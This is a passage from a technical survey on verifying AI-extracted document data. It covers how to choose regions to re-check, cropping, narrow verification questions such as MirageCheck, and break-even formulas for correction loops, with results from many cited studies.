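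Blank cells and other features of a source's layout can show where errors are likely before anyone extracts the data. On one page of election returns, the OCR tool docTR read 98.6% of the digits but put only 50.3% of the numbers in the right cells. About a third of the page's cells were blank, and docTR returned nothing for them, so later numbers shifted left. On the sales sheet, the same mistake would put the lamps total of 140 under shops in Q2. The strongest tools placed nearly every number correctly on pages with only two columns and printed zeros.

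Tables that continue on another page without repeating their labels are also risky. On three such pages in an old Iowa register, Amazon's Textract read the tables sideways and put only one of 1,494 numbers in the right cell. A program can detect blank cells, merged headers and page breaks without knowing whether the extractor handled them correctly, so these features are useful for choosing regions to inspect again even when the extractor is confident.

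Poor image quality tends to affect individual characters. On a page from Minnesota, a damaged 42 looked like 12, and both Textract and a human typist read it that way. Comparing their readings wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but the column total did. Where there is no total, a program can measure how sharp the image is around each value. This local sharpness was the fourth most influential of the 40 measurements in Kumar's system. The average sharpness of the whole page would be less helpful, since one blurred corner barely changes it.

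### Cropping and enlarging

Once a program has chosen a region, the verifier may read it better in a close-up. Models that accept images often work from a shrunken copy of a large page, which blurs small print. The model in *Look Where It Matters* (2026) starts with a low-resolution view and requests high-resolution crops only where it needs more detail. In *CropVLM*, Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025) trained a separate model to choose crops for other models to read.

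Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Again*, trained a small program to decide whether a closer look is worthwhile and where to look. For each training question, they gave the model the whole image, then the image with each of many possible crops, and measured whether the crop made the correct answer more probable. The program learned from these results. It raised InternVL2.5-8B's score on document questions from 55.8 to 78.1. Across four sets of questions, the crops corrected 107 wrong answers and made 27 right answers wrong.

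A current extractor would probably gain less than this. The models tested were small and a few years old, and they started from a very coarse view of each image. They also answered questions instead of filling in a record. The 27 spoiled answers show that a closer look can also do harm. Similarly, on chart questions, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B scored 50.8 without crops and between 47.1 and 50.3 with three other cropping methods.

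A crop may be too narrow to interpret. Zhu and colleagues point out that the verifier may need to see a number's unit or the axis for a mark on a chart. To check online chair sales in Q2, it needs the cell with the struck-out 80, the product name, both header rows and the footnote. If these are far apart, a program can supply them as several small crops.

Inspecting too much of a document can also cause mistakes. The system in *AtomCite* (2026) checks whether a cited page supports a statement and, if it doesn't, looks for the right page nearby. When the search covered five pages on either side instead of one, the precision of its corrections fell from 91.8% to 86.9%, probably because the extra pages contained more passages that resembled the right one. Its verdicts on the cited page were just as accurate as before.

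Enlarging an image can't restore detail that the scan never captured. Some of the numbers in Zhou and Snyder's scans are only nine pixels tall, and ordinary enlargement smooths them into shapes that weren't on the page. Zhou and Snyder therefore read each page at its original size first, then re-read disputed cells at five to eight times that size, enlarging them by repeating the original pixels and keeping the neighbouring cells in view. *DocClaw* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that crops, enlarges or rotates poor-quality regions before reading them again.

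### Weighing the benefit against the risk

It is worth inspecting a region if the errors this is likely to remove, weighted by the damage they do, exceed the errors it is likely to introduce plus the cost of looking:

net benefit = damage × (chance wrong × chance of fixing − chance right × chance of spoiling) − cost

Damage here means the number of values or answers that depend on the region. The next table assumes the verifier has a 42% chance of fixing a wrong value and a 2% chance of making a correct value wrong, as explained in the discussion of corrections. It leaves out the resources needed to inspect a region.

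| Region | Chance wrong | Damage | Errors removed | Errors introduced | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header over 40 cells | 10% | 40 | 1.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Footnote affecting one value | 30% | 1 | 0.126 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| Total used in three answers | 5% | 3 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.01 |

The net benefit of inspecting the header again is 40 × (0.10 × 0.42 − 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.96. The footnote is three times as likely to be wrong, but the header comes first because it affects 40 times as many values. The total is hardly worth inspecting again. The footnote's net benefit depends on how many values it affects. The footnote on the sales sheet gives the unit for eleven amounts, so with the same 30% chance of being wrong, its net benefit would be 1.23 and it would come before the header.

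The cost of inspecting a region has to be in the same units as the damage from errors. If correcting a wrong value later costs a company €10 and each inspection costs €0.50, an inspection costs the equivalent of 0.05 errors. At that cost, the header and the footnote are still worth inspecting, but the total isn't.

Inspecting a region again would do more harm than good if the region is very likely to be right, even if inspection used no resources. With these rates, the harm and good balance when the chance of an error is 0.02 ÷ (0.42 + 0.02), or about 4.5%. This threshold is the same when an error would damage more cells, because spoiling a correct header affects as many cells as fixing a wrong one.

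The break-even point is sensitive to the chance that the verifier changes a correct value to a wrong one. If that chance were 5% instead of 2%, the break-even point would rise to about 10.6%, and inspecting the header again would introduce slightly more errors than it removed. The footnote would then rank first. A company that hasn't measured this chance for its own verifier therefore can't rely on this ranking.

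The program can estimate the chance that a region is wrong from calibrated scores or from how often similar regions were wrong in the past. That chance rises sharply when a total doesn't add up. If one of the four amounts in the desks row or their total must be wrong, each has about a 20% chance of being the error, well above the threshold. When the total fails for a Milwaukee column with 693 rows, the chance for each cell is only about 0.14%. A verifier that re-read all the cells and replaced every value it disagreed with would probably add errors, so the program needs a subtotal or another signal to narrow the search.

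Some systems use similar criteria without a formula. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for factual errors in images and chooses what to inspect next by how clear a detail is, whether outside evidence can confirm it and how much it could affect the verdict. An explicit formula is easier to test, because evaluators can compare each estimated rate with the observed rate.

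### Omissions and random checks

Most of these signals describe values already in the record. An omitted value has no confidence score and no text to search for, so a program that uses the record to choose what to inspect will never choose it. In the tax judgments, experts rejected only four of the 78 legal issues the model extracted. But the model found only 70% of the issues one expert identified and 82% of those the other identified. Piccioli and colleagues' check on legal references does not find the missing issues.

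To find omissions, a program has to start from the source. If the extractor stores the location of each value, the program can list the rows and passages that no field refers to. On the sales sheet, this would reveal a missing lamps row even if the sheet had no totals. Zhou and Snyder's system looks for unusually wide gaps between the rows it has detected, since a gap may contain a row it missed. In a record with fixed fields, every null is a possible omission and should have its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

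Some errors will still produce no warning. Suppose the sales sheet had no totals and the extractor recorded the struck-out 80 for chairs. The digits are sharp, the number appears in the source, and the extractor may assign it high confidence. Someone who inspects only suspicious regions would never learn that the system makes this mistake, so a few checks should be random. These checks should sample unflagged regions of the source rather than fields in the record, because a sample of fields would miss anything the extractor left out.

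A small sample can be falsely reassuring. The verifier in the earlier example accepted 1,098 values, of which 15 were wrong. A random check of 100 has about one chance in four of finding no errors, while a check of 300 would almost certainly find at least one. If a random check of 100 values finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A person should make these checks, or the program should record the verifier's answers without changing any values. Many of the regions will be below the 4.5% threshold, where automatic corrections would do more harm than good. The results should also stay separate from those for flagged regions, which contain more errors than the rest of the source. If the random checks show that headers are wrong more often than the formula's estimate, more headers are worth inspecting.

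## Asking the verifier a question that can expose an error

After a program selects a cell to recheck, someone has to decide what to ask about it. Suppose the extractor lost the strikethrough and recorded online chair sales in Q2 as 80 (thousand euros) instead of the current figure, 60. The table gives four ways to check that cell.

| Check | What the verifier receives | What it does | How it can miss the error |
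|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The sheet and the record | Answers "Is this record right?" | It finds an 80 in the cell and accepts the record |
| Visible correction | The sheet and the recorded 80 | Confirms the value or replaces it | The 80 influences its reading |
| Blind re-extraction | The sheet and the field's description | Reads the amount again, and a program compares the readings | It makes the same mistake and reads 80 |
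| Narrow question | The cell and its headers | Answers "Which numbers here have a line through them?" | Nobody suspects a strikethrough, so nobody asks about it |

A verdict question leaves the verifier to decide what to look for, while the narrow question directs it to a detail that would look different if the record were wrong, because the 80 is crossed out only if it is out of date. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies a similar idea to checking solutions to problems. One component proposes specific errors and another checks each one, because judging one named error appears to be easier than judging a whole solution.

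### How often verifiers accept wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the verdict question on six small open models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question about an image, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Across right and wrong answers together, 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

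The researchers also had every model judge all six models' wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. Because these are odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the low end and about 90% at the high end. The models tended to favour their own right answers too, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones.

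A verifier can accept two answers that contradict each other. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer, then asked it about a different answer to each question. It accepted both answers in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 pairs, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and the model accepted both in 63 of those. Someone building a verifier can run the same test on the sales sheet by asking separately whether the figure is 80 and whether it is 60. If the verifier accepts both, its approval of the 80 is no evidence that the figure is correct.

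### Why looking again is often not enough

To test whether the verifiers were using the image properly, the researchers replaced each image with a similar one and repeated the question. The verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The image therefore affected their verdicts but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

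Directing the verifier to the right place didn't clearly help either. For 194 cases, the researchers cropped the image to the region that people had marked as relevant. Acceptance fell by 13.7 points for wrong answers and by 23.8 points for right ones. The sample is too small to show that cropping did harm, but choosing a good region doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

Another possible explanation is that seeing the proposed answer biased the verifier. When the models answered again without seeing it, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Of 1,503 pooled wrong answers, the second attempt corrected only 125, or 8.3%. Another 240 second attempts produced a different error or an unclear answer. A program that compares the two answers could still flag those, but about three-quarters of the errors would cause no disagreement.

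Blind re-extraction should work better when the model has to read text rather than interpret a scan. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026) uses it to check computer-generated images of completed forms. A model reads each form without seeing the intended answers, a program compares the model's answers with the intended ones field by field, and the system makes a new image if any field doesn't match.

Repeating an extraction can expose errors that change from run to run. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, seven models each extracted the same data five times. They got 76.4% of the values right every time, 4.4% wrong every time, and 19.2% right in some runs and wrong in others. A second extraction may expose errors in the values that vary, but it can expose a value that is always wrong only if the model gives different wrong answers.

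Repeated extraction can also recover items that one run missed. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) reports three runs of GPT-5.4 on the same 158 items. Each run got 143 to 145 right, and combining their results brought the total to 154. Combining runs helps with omissions, but when one run reports 80 and another reports 60, someone still has to choose between them.

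### Turning a disagreement into a test

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy called MirageCheck, which uses a disagreement to decide what to look at. It rechecks only the answers that the verifier has already accepted, and uses the same model throughout, with a new conversation for each step:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, which produces a rival. It then receives both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them.
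2. **Measure.** The model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the written observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer.

On the sales sheet, the recorded value is 80 and the rival might be 60. The neutral question is "Which numbers in the cell have a line through them?" The observer reports a line through the 80, so the last step picks 60. Proposing the rival isn't evidence against the 80, because a report of a line through the 60 instead would have confirmed the recorded value.

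A small experiment shows why the question has to separate the two answers. Five models judged whether a marked region lay in, for example, the left or right half of an image. Without help, they were correct in 48.3% of attempts. Accuracy rose to 57.3% when they were told the region's horizontal position, which settles the question. It was 44.3% when they were instead told the vertical position, which was true but irrelevant.

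Hiding the two competing answers from the observer during the measurement also helped. When the observer could see them, the false acceptance rate rose by 3.0 points. Revealing in the last step which answer was the original made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

MirageCheck gets its rival answer from a blind second attempt. This is a weak point because the second attempt usually repeats the original error, leaving the first step with nothing to contrast. In extraction, rivals can also come from arithmetic. For example, the chairs row adds up only if the figure is 60. The most common kinds of error are another source of plausible alternatives, even when a second reading produces none.

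| Recorded value | Rival | Question that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 80 for chairs, online, Q2 | 60 | Which numbers in this cell have a line through them? |
| 200 for desks, shops, under Q2 | The same 200 under Q1 | Which columns does the heading "Q1" span? |
| 120 euros for desks, online, Q1 | 120,000 euros | What unit does the footnote give? |
| 50 for lamps, shops, Q2 | No value | What, if anything, does this cell contain? |

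None of these questions includes the recorded value, so the verifier can't simply agree with it. A program could prepare the questions in advance for each kind of field. But nobody will have prepared a rival or a question for an error they didn't anticipate, which is one reason to keep the random checks.

### What the remedy costs in right answers

The next table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. In the second method, the verifier describes the relevant parts of the image before it sees the proposed answer. The false rejection rates are calculated from the paper's other figures.

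| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict question | 71.0% | 18.6% |
| Description first, then verdict | 59.4% | 26.1% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% |

The paper's headline result is the 14.6-point drop between the last two methods. A second table, which breaks the results down by dataset, implies a 19.4-point drop, although both tables should average the same 30 combinations. The figures above come from the table that gives 14.6.

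MirageCheck accepts far fewer wrong answers but rejects nearly twice as many right ones. Greater strictness doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one dataset, MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate from 72.5% to 40.3%. Withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it only to 66.3%, and withdrawing acceptances whenever a blind second answer disagreed lowered it to 64.9%. MirageCheck uses about nine model requests per item, but the number of requests doesn't explain the gain either. In a separate comparison, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts had a false acceptance rate of 76.0%, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck.

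False rejections matter more with a good extractor than in these experiments, where the models started with only about 41% of their answers right. At these rates, in the earlier example of 1,200 fields with 60 errors, the verdict question would catch 17 errors and flag about 210 right values. MirageCheck would catch 33 errors and flag about 405 right values.

The trade-off between caught errors and false flags is better for cells that already look suspicious. If half of 100 such cells were wrong, MirageCheck would catch about 28 errors instead of 15 and flag about 18 correct values instead of 9. Narrow questions are therefore well suited to re-checking only the suspicious cells.

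### Five rounds of feedback

Jin and colleagues also gave the model the verifier's verdict and explanation for its current answer and had it answer again, for five rounds. With the ordinary verdict question, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong after the last round but had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The feedback prompt may have contributed, because it asked for a "corrected answer" regardless of the verdict.

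With MirageCheck in the same loop, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. The better check kept the loop from lowering accuracy but barely improved it, because detecting a wrong answer doesn't give the model a better one.

### Newer models and documents

The 71% figure is probably too pessimistic for a modern extractor working on ordinary documents, because the six models are small and medical images are hard to interpret. In a smaller comparison by the same researchers, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

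A stronger model doesn't necessarily make the verdict question reliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished pieces of code were correct, and the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Judging code requires working out how a program will behave, which is much harder than reading a cell, so this result is stronger evidence about open-ended verdicts than about extraction.

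*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a record against its source. It compares clinical notes that match the transcript of a consultation with copies that each contain a single error. It tests eight versions of a general question about the note's quality. The table gives the chance that the verifier scored the faulty note below the good one. Random guessing would give 50%.

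| Error in the note | Faulty note scored lower |
|---|---|
| Something added or altered | 79–94% |
| Something left out | 50–63% |

The verifier did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Asking directly whether anything important was missing didn't make the verifier reliable, and neither did rewording the question or combining eight verdicts. Some of the improvement from listing facts may come from extra reasoning, which the eight general versions of the question didn't allow. Most notes with omissions still went unflagged, but the facts in a short table are easier to list than those in a conversation, so the procedure may work better on tables.

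The most direct evidence on extraction from documents comes from *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna extracted records of PET plastic recycling experiments from research papers. GPT-OSS-120B then received each record with the full paper, judged every field and proposed corrections. It had to cite the passages it relied on before giving a verdict, so this is a stricter form of visible correction.

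People reviewed 112 of the records and agreed with the verifier on 96, or 85.7%. They also reviewed 120 of its proposed corrections:

| Result of the correction | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed a real error | 59 |
| Replaced one acceptable value with another | 57 |
| Was wrong | 4 |

The verifier rarely did harm, but nearly half of its corrections were unnecessary. Many of the real errors came from mixing up similar experiments in the same paper. The 85.7% figure doesn't estimate accuracy on a typical record, because the researchers deliberately included all 51 cases in which the verifier disagreed with a program that compared the records with reference data. The verifier was right in 43 of those cases. It did worse on the 12 records that both it and the program rejected. The published counts imply that people upheld only four of those rejections. The verifier also can't find experiments that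 the extractor left out, because it receives one extracted record at a time.

### A grader that sees the first values

Showing the verifier the first model's value can help it, though the value may also bias it. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) tested this on contracts. A model extracted items such as the parties, the dates and the governing law. A grader received the same text and instructions as the extractor, along with the extracted values. It scored each field and corrected the values it judged wrong.

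| | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor matches the correct value | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Grader matches the correct value | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Grader matches the extractor | 86.3% | 78.4% |

Han and Jalagam suggest that the grader did better because examining a proposed value is easier than finding one. That would support the usual case for verification, but their experiment can't establish it because they didn't have the grader extract the same fields without seeing the first values. They also don't name the grader's model. If it was stronger than the extractor, it might have reached 80.5% without seeing the extractor's values.

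A second test in the paper doesn't fill this gap. When the system failed to find some values, it tried again, which raised the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.81 with one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 with another. But on the second attempt, the model also saw the values already extracted. A proper control would give the grader's model the same contracts and instructions without the first values. Comparing the two results would show whether seeing those values helped.

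The three percentages limit what the grader could have achieved. It changed 13.7% of the values and raised accuracy by 7.2 points. If the paper counts matches the same way throughout, the grader must have corrected between 27% and 39% of the wrong values and introduced errors into no more than 4.4% of the right ones. At least three-fifths of the wrong values therefore stayed wrong, even though accuracy improved overall.

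A company that uses visible correction can keep a record of why each value changed. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a verifier that only produces another plausible solution can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The paper recommends recording whether the check found an arithmetic mismatch or a broken constraint, and whether the final answer changed. On the sales sheet, changing 80 to 60 because the row doesn't add up is easy to justify, but a change with no stated inconsistency should go to a person.

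### Showing the evidence without the reasoning

Another option is to show the verifier the result and the evidence for it, but not the first model's reasoning. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for questions about satellite and aerial images, which a model answers with tools that detect objects, measure areas and process image data. In one example, a tool measured the area covered by small vehicles as 506.6 square metres. It gave no error message, but it had counted a swimming pool as part of the vehicles. After the verifier detected this, a new measurement gave 34.2 square metres.

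Each tool must return evidence with its result, such as the outlines of the objects it found, the data it used and the number of valid pixels. A program first checks that the required evidence is there and that the call isn't a repeat. The verifier, which is the same model in a separate conversation, then receives the image, the question, the tool call, the result, the evidence and a score for how well that tool has worked on similar tasks. It can accept the result, reject it or request more evidence. Only accepted results go into the history from which the model writes its final answer.

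Liu and colleagues measured what each part added, using GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

| Version | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 64.9 | 21.1 | 26.4 |
| With verification | 66.9 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| With verification and past performance | 68.1 | 23.6 | 31.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The full system solved about eight more of EarthBench's 248 tasks and used 19% more tokens. The verifier asked for more evidence in 545 of the 569 tasks in which a result failed a check, and it later accepted a result in 520 of those 545. A yes-or-no verdict gives the first model much less information.

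The researchers also measured error propagation, which they define as the share of tasks with a wrong tool result that also had a matching wrong final answer. It fell from 93–97% without the verifier to 70–76% with it. The two versions made errors on different tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

It isn't clear how much hiding the reasoning contributed, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a verifier that could see it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested something similar by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. A review in a new conversation, with only the finished work, had an F1 score of 28.6 out of 100. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1, a difference small enough to be chance. A second review in the original conversation, with the first one still visible, scored 21.7. Starting a new conversation takes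 little effort and seems better than asking twice in the same one, but a general request for errors still isn't a good test.

For extraction, the evidence could be the cell's address, the headers above it, the source of its unit and any formatting, such as strikethrough. The verifier should get these from the original file where possible, because the extractor's text may already have lost the formatting.

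## Correcting errors, repeating the check and stopping

When a verifier rejects a value, a model called the *corrector* produces a replacement. The corrector can be the extractor, the verifier or a third model. It may fix a wrong value, but it may also change a correct value that the verifier rejected by mistake. A round of checking and correcting can therefore add errors, and it is most likely to do so when the extractor was already accurate.

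### The error rate after one round

Four rates determine the outcome of a round:

- *a* is the verifier's false acceptance rate.
- *s* is the share of rejected wrong values that the corrector fixes.
- *r* is the verifier's false rejection rate.
- *d* is the share of rejected right values that the corrector makes wrong.

Suppose a share *e* of the fields is wrong at the start. The verifier catches e(1 − a), as a share of all fields, and the corrector fixes e(1 − a)s. The verifier also flags (1 − e)r by mistake, and the corrector spoils (1 − e)rd. The error rate after the round is

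e′ = e − e(1 − a)s + (1 − e)rd

The table applies this to two records of 1,000 fields, with made-up rates of a = 0.4, s = 0.7, r = 0.05 and d = 0.4.

| | 10% wrong at the start | 2% wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong values flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong values fixed | 42 | 8.4 |
| Right values flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Right values spoiled | 18 | 19.6 |
| Wrong values after the round | 76 | 31.2 |

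The verifier and the corrector perform equally well in both cases. The more accurate record gets worse because it has only 20 errors to fix, and the corrector can introduce new ones in any of the 980 correct values.

With these rates, each wrong value has a 42% chance of becoming right (0.6 × 0.7), and each right value has a 2% chance of becoming wrong (0.05 × 0.4). The round makes no difference overall when the corrector fixes as many values as it spoils, so that e(1 − a)s = (1 − e)rd. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

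e* = rd / ((1 − a)s + rd) = 0.02 / 0.44 ≈ 4.5%

Above 4.5%, a round lowers the error rate. Below it, the company would do better to leave the record alone.

Avoiding damage lowers the break-even point more than catching extra errors does. Halving the false acceptance rate lowers it to 3.4%, and a corrector that fixed every wrong value it received would lower it to 3.2%. Halving either the false rejection rate or the damage rate lowers it to 2.3%. However, the formula treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out missing rows.

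Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out the same balance for any extra model call. If 75% of answers are right at the start, then to raise accuracy, the share of wrong answers the call fixes must be more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. If 95% are right at the start, it must be more than 19 times.

The rates at which a model fixes and spoils answers depend on the set-up, so a company can't assume that one model's rates apply to another. Reitich gave two small models each other's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had them solve the problems again. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 answers and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In another test, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them,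 or 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

### Repeating the round

If the four rates stay the same, each round closes 44% of the gap between the current error rate and 4.5%. The table gives the number of wrong fields out of 1,000.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 63 | 55 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 31 | 37 | 41 | 43 | 44 |

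Both records end up with about 45 wrong fields. Repeated rounds therefore settle at the break-even point, and more rounds can't take the record below it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result for models that reconsider their own answers. They used rates calculated from one round to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy of eight models on questions in subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

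Constant rates are less plausible in extraction, because the corrector tends to fix the easy errors first. Suppose half of the 100 wrong values are slips, which a round fixes 80% of the time, and the other half are errors caused by smudges and unclear headers, which a round fixes 4% of the time. The average is 42%, as before. After one round, 10 slips and 48 hard errors remain, and the average chance of fixing them has dropped to 17%. If the same chance applies to the 18 values that the corrector spoiled, the second round fixes 13 errors and creates 18. The number of wrong fields then rises from 76 to 81, instead of falling to 63 as it would at constant rates.

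An experiment in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that something like this happens in practice. The small model Qwen2.5-3B revised its solutions to 200 school mathematics problems. In the first round it fixed 42.3% of its wrong solutions and spoiled 2.0% of the right ones, almost the same as the made-up rates above. If the first-round rates had held, its accuracy would have risen from 74.0% to about 94% in five rounds, but it reached only 87.5%. With a sample this small, chance could explain part of the shortfall.

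A stronger model's errors, which are harder for a verifier to catch, may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" mistakes. If so, a better extractor can push a loop below its break-even point both by leaving fewer errors to fix and by making those errors harder to fix.

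### Models that correct their own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their answers and try again without outside feedback. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains, but in experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

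Reitich points out that GPT-4 had little to gain. It started with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, and had eight fewer right answers after the first round. So it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and possibly as many as 17.

Some, but not all, newer models benefit from reviewing their own work. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation make its recommendation invalid. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two.

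Repeated self-checking goes wrong partly because the verifier gets worse at recognizing right answers. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model checked its solution, looked for the first wrong step and started again from there. Over successive rounds, the models flagged a growing share of wrong answers but accepted a shrinking share of right ones. This may be partly a selection effect. If a right answer is still in the loop after three rounds, the verifier has already rejected it three times, so it is probably one that the verifier finds hard to recognize.

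Overall, the loop made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues also tried taking nine verdicts and correcting an answer only if all nine rejected it, which lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%. When a perfect verifier identified the wrong answers, the same procedure produced gains of 20–40%. The weak point was therefore the verdict, since the models could often fix an error once it had been correctly identified.

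### A loop for clinical notes

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on a correction loop for extraction. An extractor reads clinical notes and answers yes or no for six symptoms and for a family history of colorectal cancer. For each yes, a verifier checks that the extractor's quotation is in the note and supports the finding. For each no, it searches the note for evidence that the extractor missed. A corrector then rereads the note and keeps or changes the label, but it must supply a quotation to change a no to a yes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fills all the roles.

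The researchers compared 4,033 labels with a clinician's. The loop fixed 98 wrong labels and spoiled 35 right ones. The published precision and recall imply that the error rate fell from about 8.9% to 7.4%, which means the loop fixed about 27% of the wrong labels and spoiled about 1% of the right ones. At those rates, the break-even point is a starting error rate of roughly 3.4%, where the loop would fix as many labels as it spoiled. The next table gives the starting error rate for each finding, calculated in the same way.

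| Finding | Wrong at the start | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 22% | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal pain | 15% | 43 | 8 |
| Rectal bleeding | 8% | 20 | 1 |
| Diarrhea | 6% | 2 | 7 |
| Constipation | 4% | 4 | 5 |
| Weight loss | 4% | 1 | 3 |
| Family history | 3% | 7 | 2 |

The loop improved results for the three findings that the extractor got wrong most often, and made them slightly worse for the next three. The type of error mattered too. For rectal pain, most errors were yes answers that the note didn't support, which the verifier was best at catching. For diarrhea, constipation and weight loss, most were symptoms that the extractor had missed. For family history, the loop reduced errors but arguably made the output less useful, because the final output included only three of the 18 real cases, down from five.

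In Jin and colleagues' loop, the corrector could keep a flagged label, although the prompt discouraged it, and this probably limited the damage. Of the 367 labels the verifier flagged, 226 were unchanged at the end of the loop.

Hooman and colleagues also tried to recover missed symptoms by rechecking 571 "no" labels about which the extractor had been uncertain. Only 53 were wrong. The recheck corrected five of these but changed 35 right labels to wrong ones. At those rates, more than 40% of the labels would have to be wrong for the recheck to correct more errors than it introduced. The uncertain labels were more likely than average to be wrong, but the corrector was too poor at fixing them for this to help.

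Another 59 labels were still changing when the loop reached its limit of five rounds. A label left the loop if the corrector kept it, so these must have changed in every round. With only two possible labels, each ended as the opposite of its original only because the limit was an odd number. The system sent these cases to a person, along with two in which the correction step had failed. Together they were 1.5% of all labels.

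One clinician supplied all the reference labels, so some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion. Still, the published counts are detailed enough to check and are consistent with each other.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, report a larger gain on 10,000 company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a loop of up to three corrections raised F1 from 0.903 to 0.943, at 2.3 times the cost of a single pass. The verifier had useful rules to check against, such as that a company's assets must equal its liabilities plus equity. On ambiguous text, the loop sometimes switched back and forth between two readings and settled on the less likely one. Ambiguous text accounted for 39.3% of the loop's errors in the sample the researchers examined, compared with 3.0%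 for the single pass.

These results need caution because the paper's main claims conflict with its table. The researchers say that a cheaper design recovers 89% of the loop's gain at 1.15 times the cost of the single pass. In the table, this design has an F1 of 0.924, which recovers only about half of the gain, and it costs $0.148 per document, less than the single pass at $0.187.

### Limiting what a correction can change

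A corrector that rewrites the whole record can introduce an error into any correct value, including those the verifier accepted. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) describes a case in which regenerating an extraction introduced new errors that took another round to remove. The system in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) avoids this by retrying only the value that failed its check. In the formula, the damage rate is zero for values the corrector can't change.

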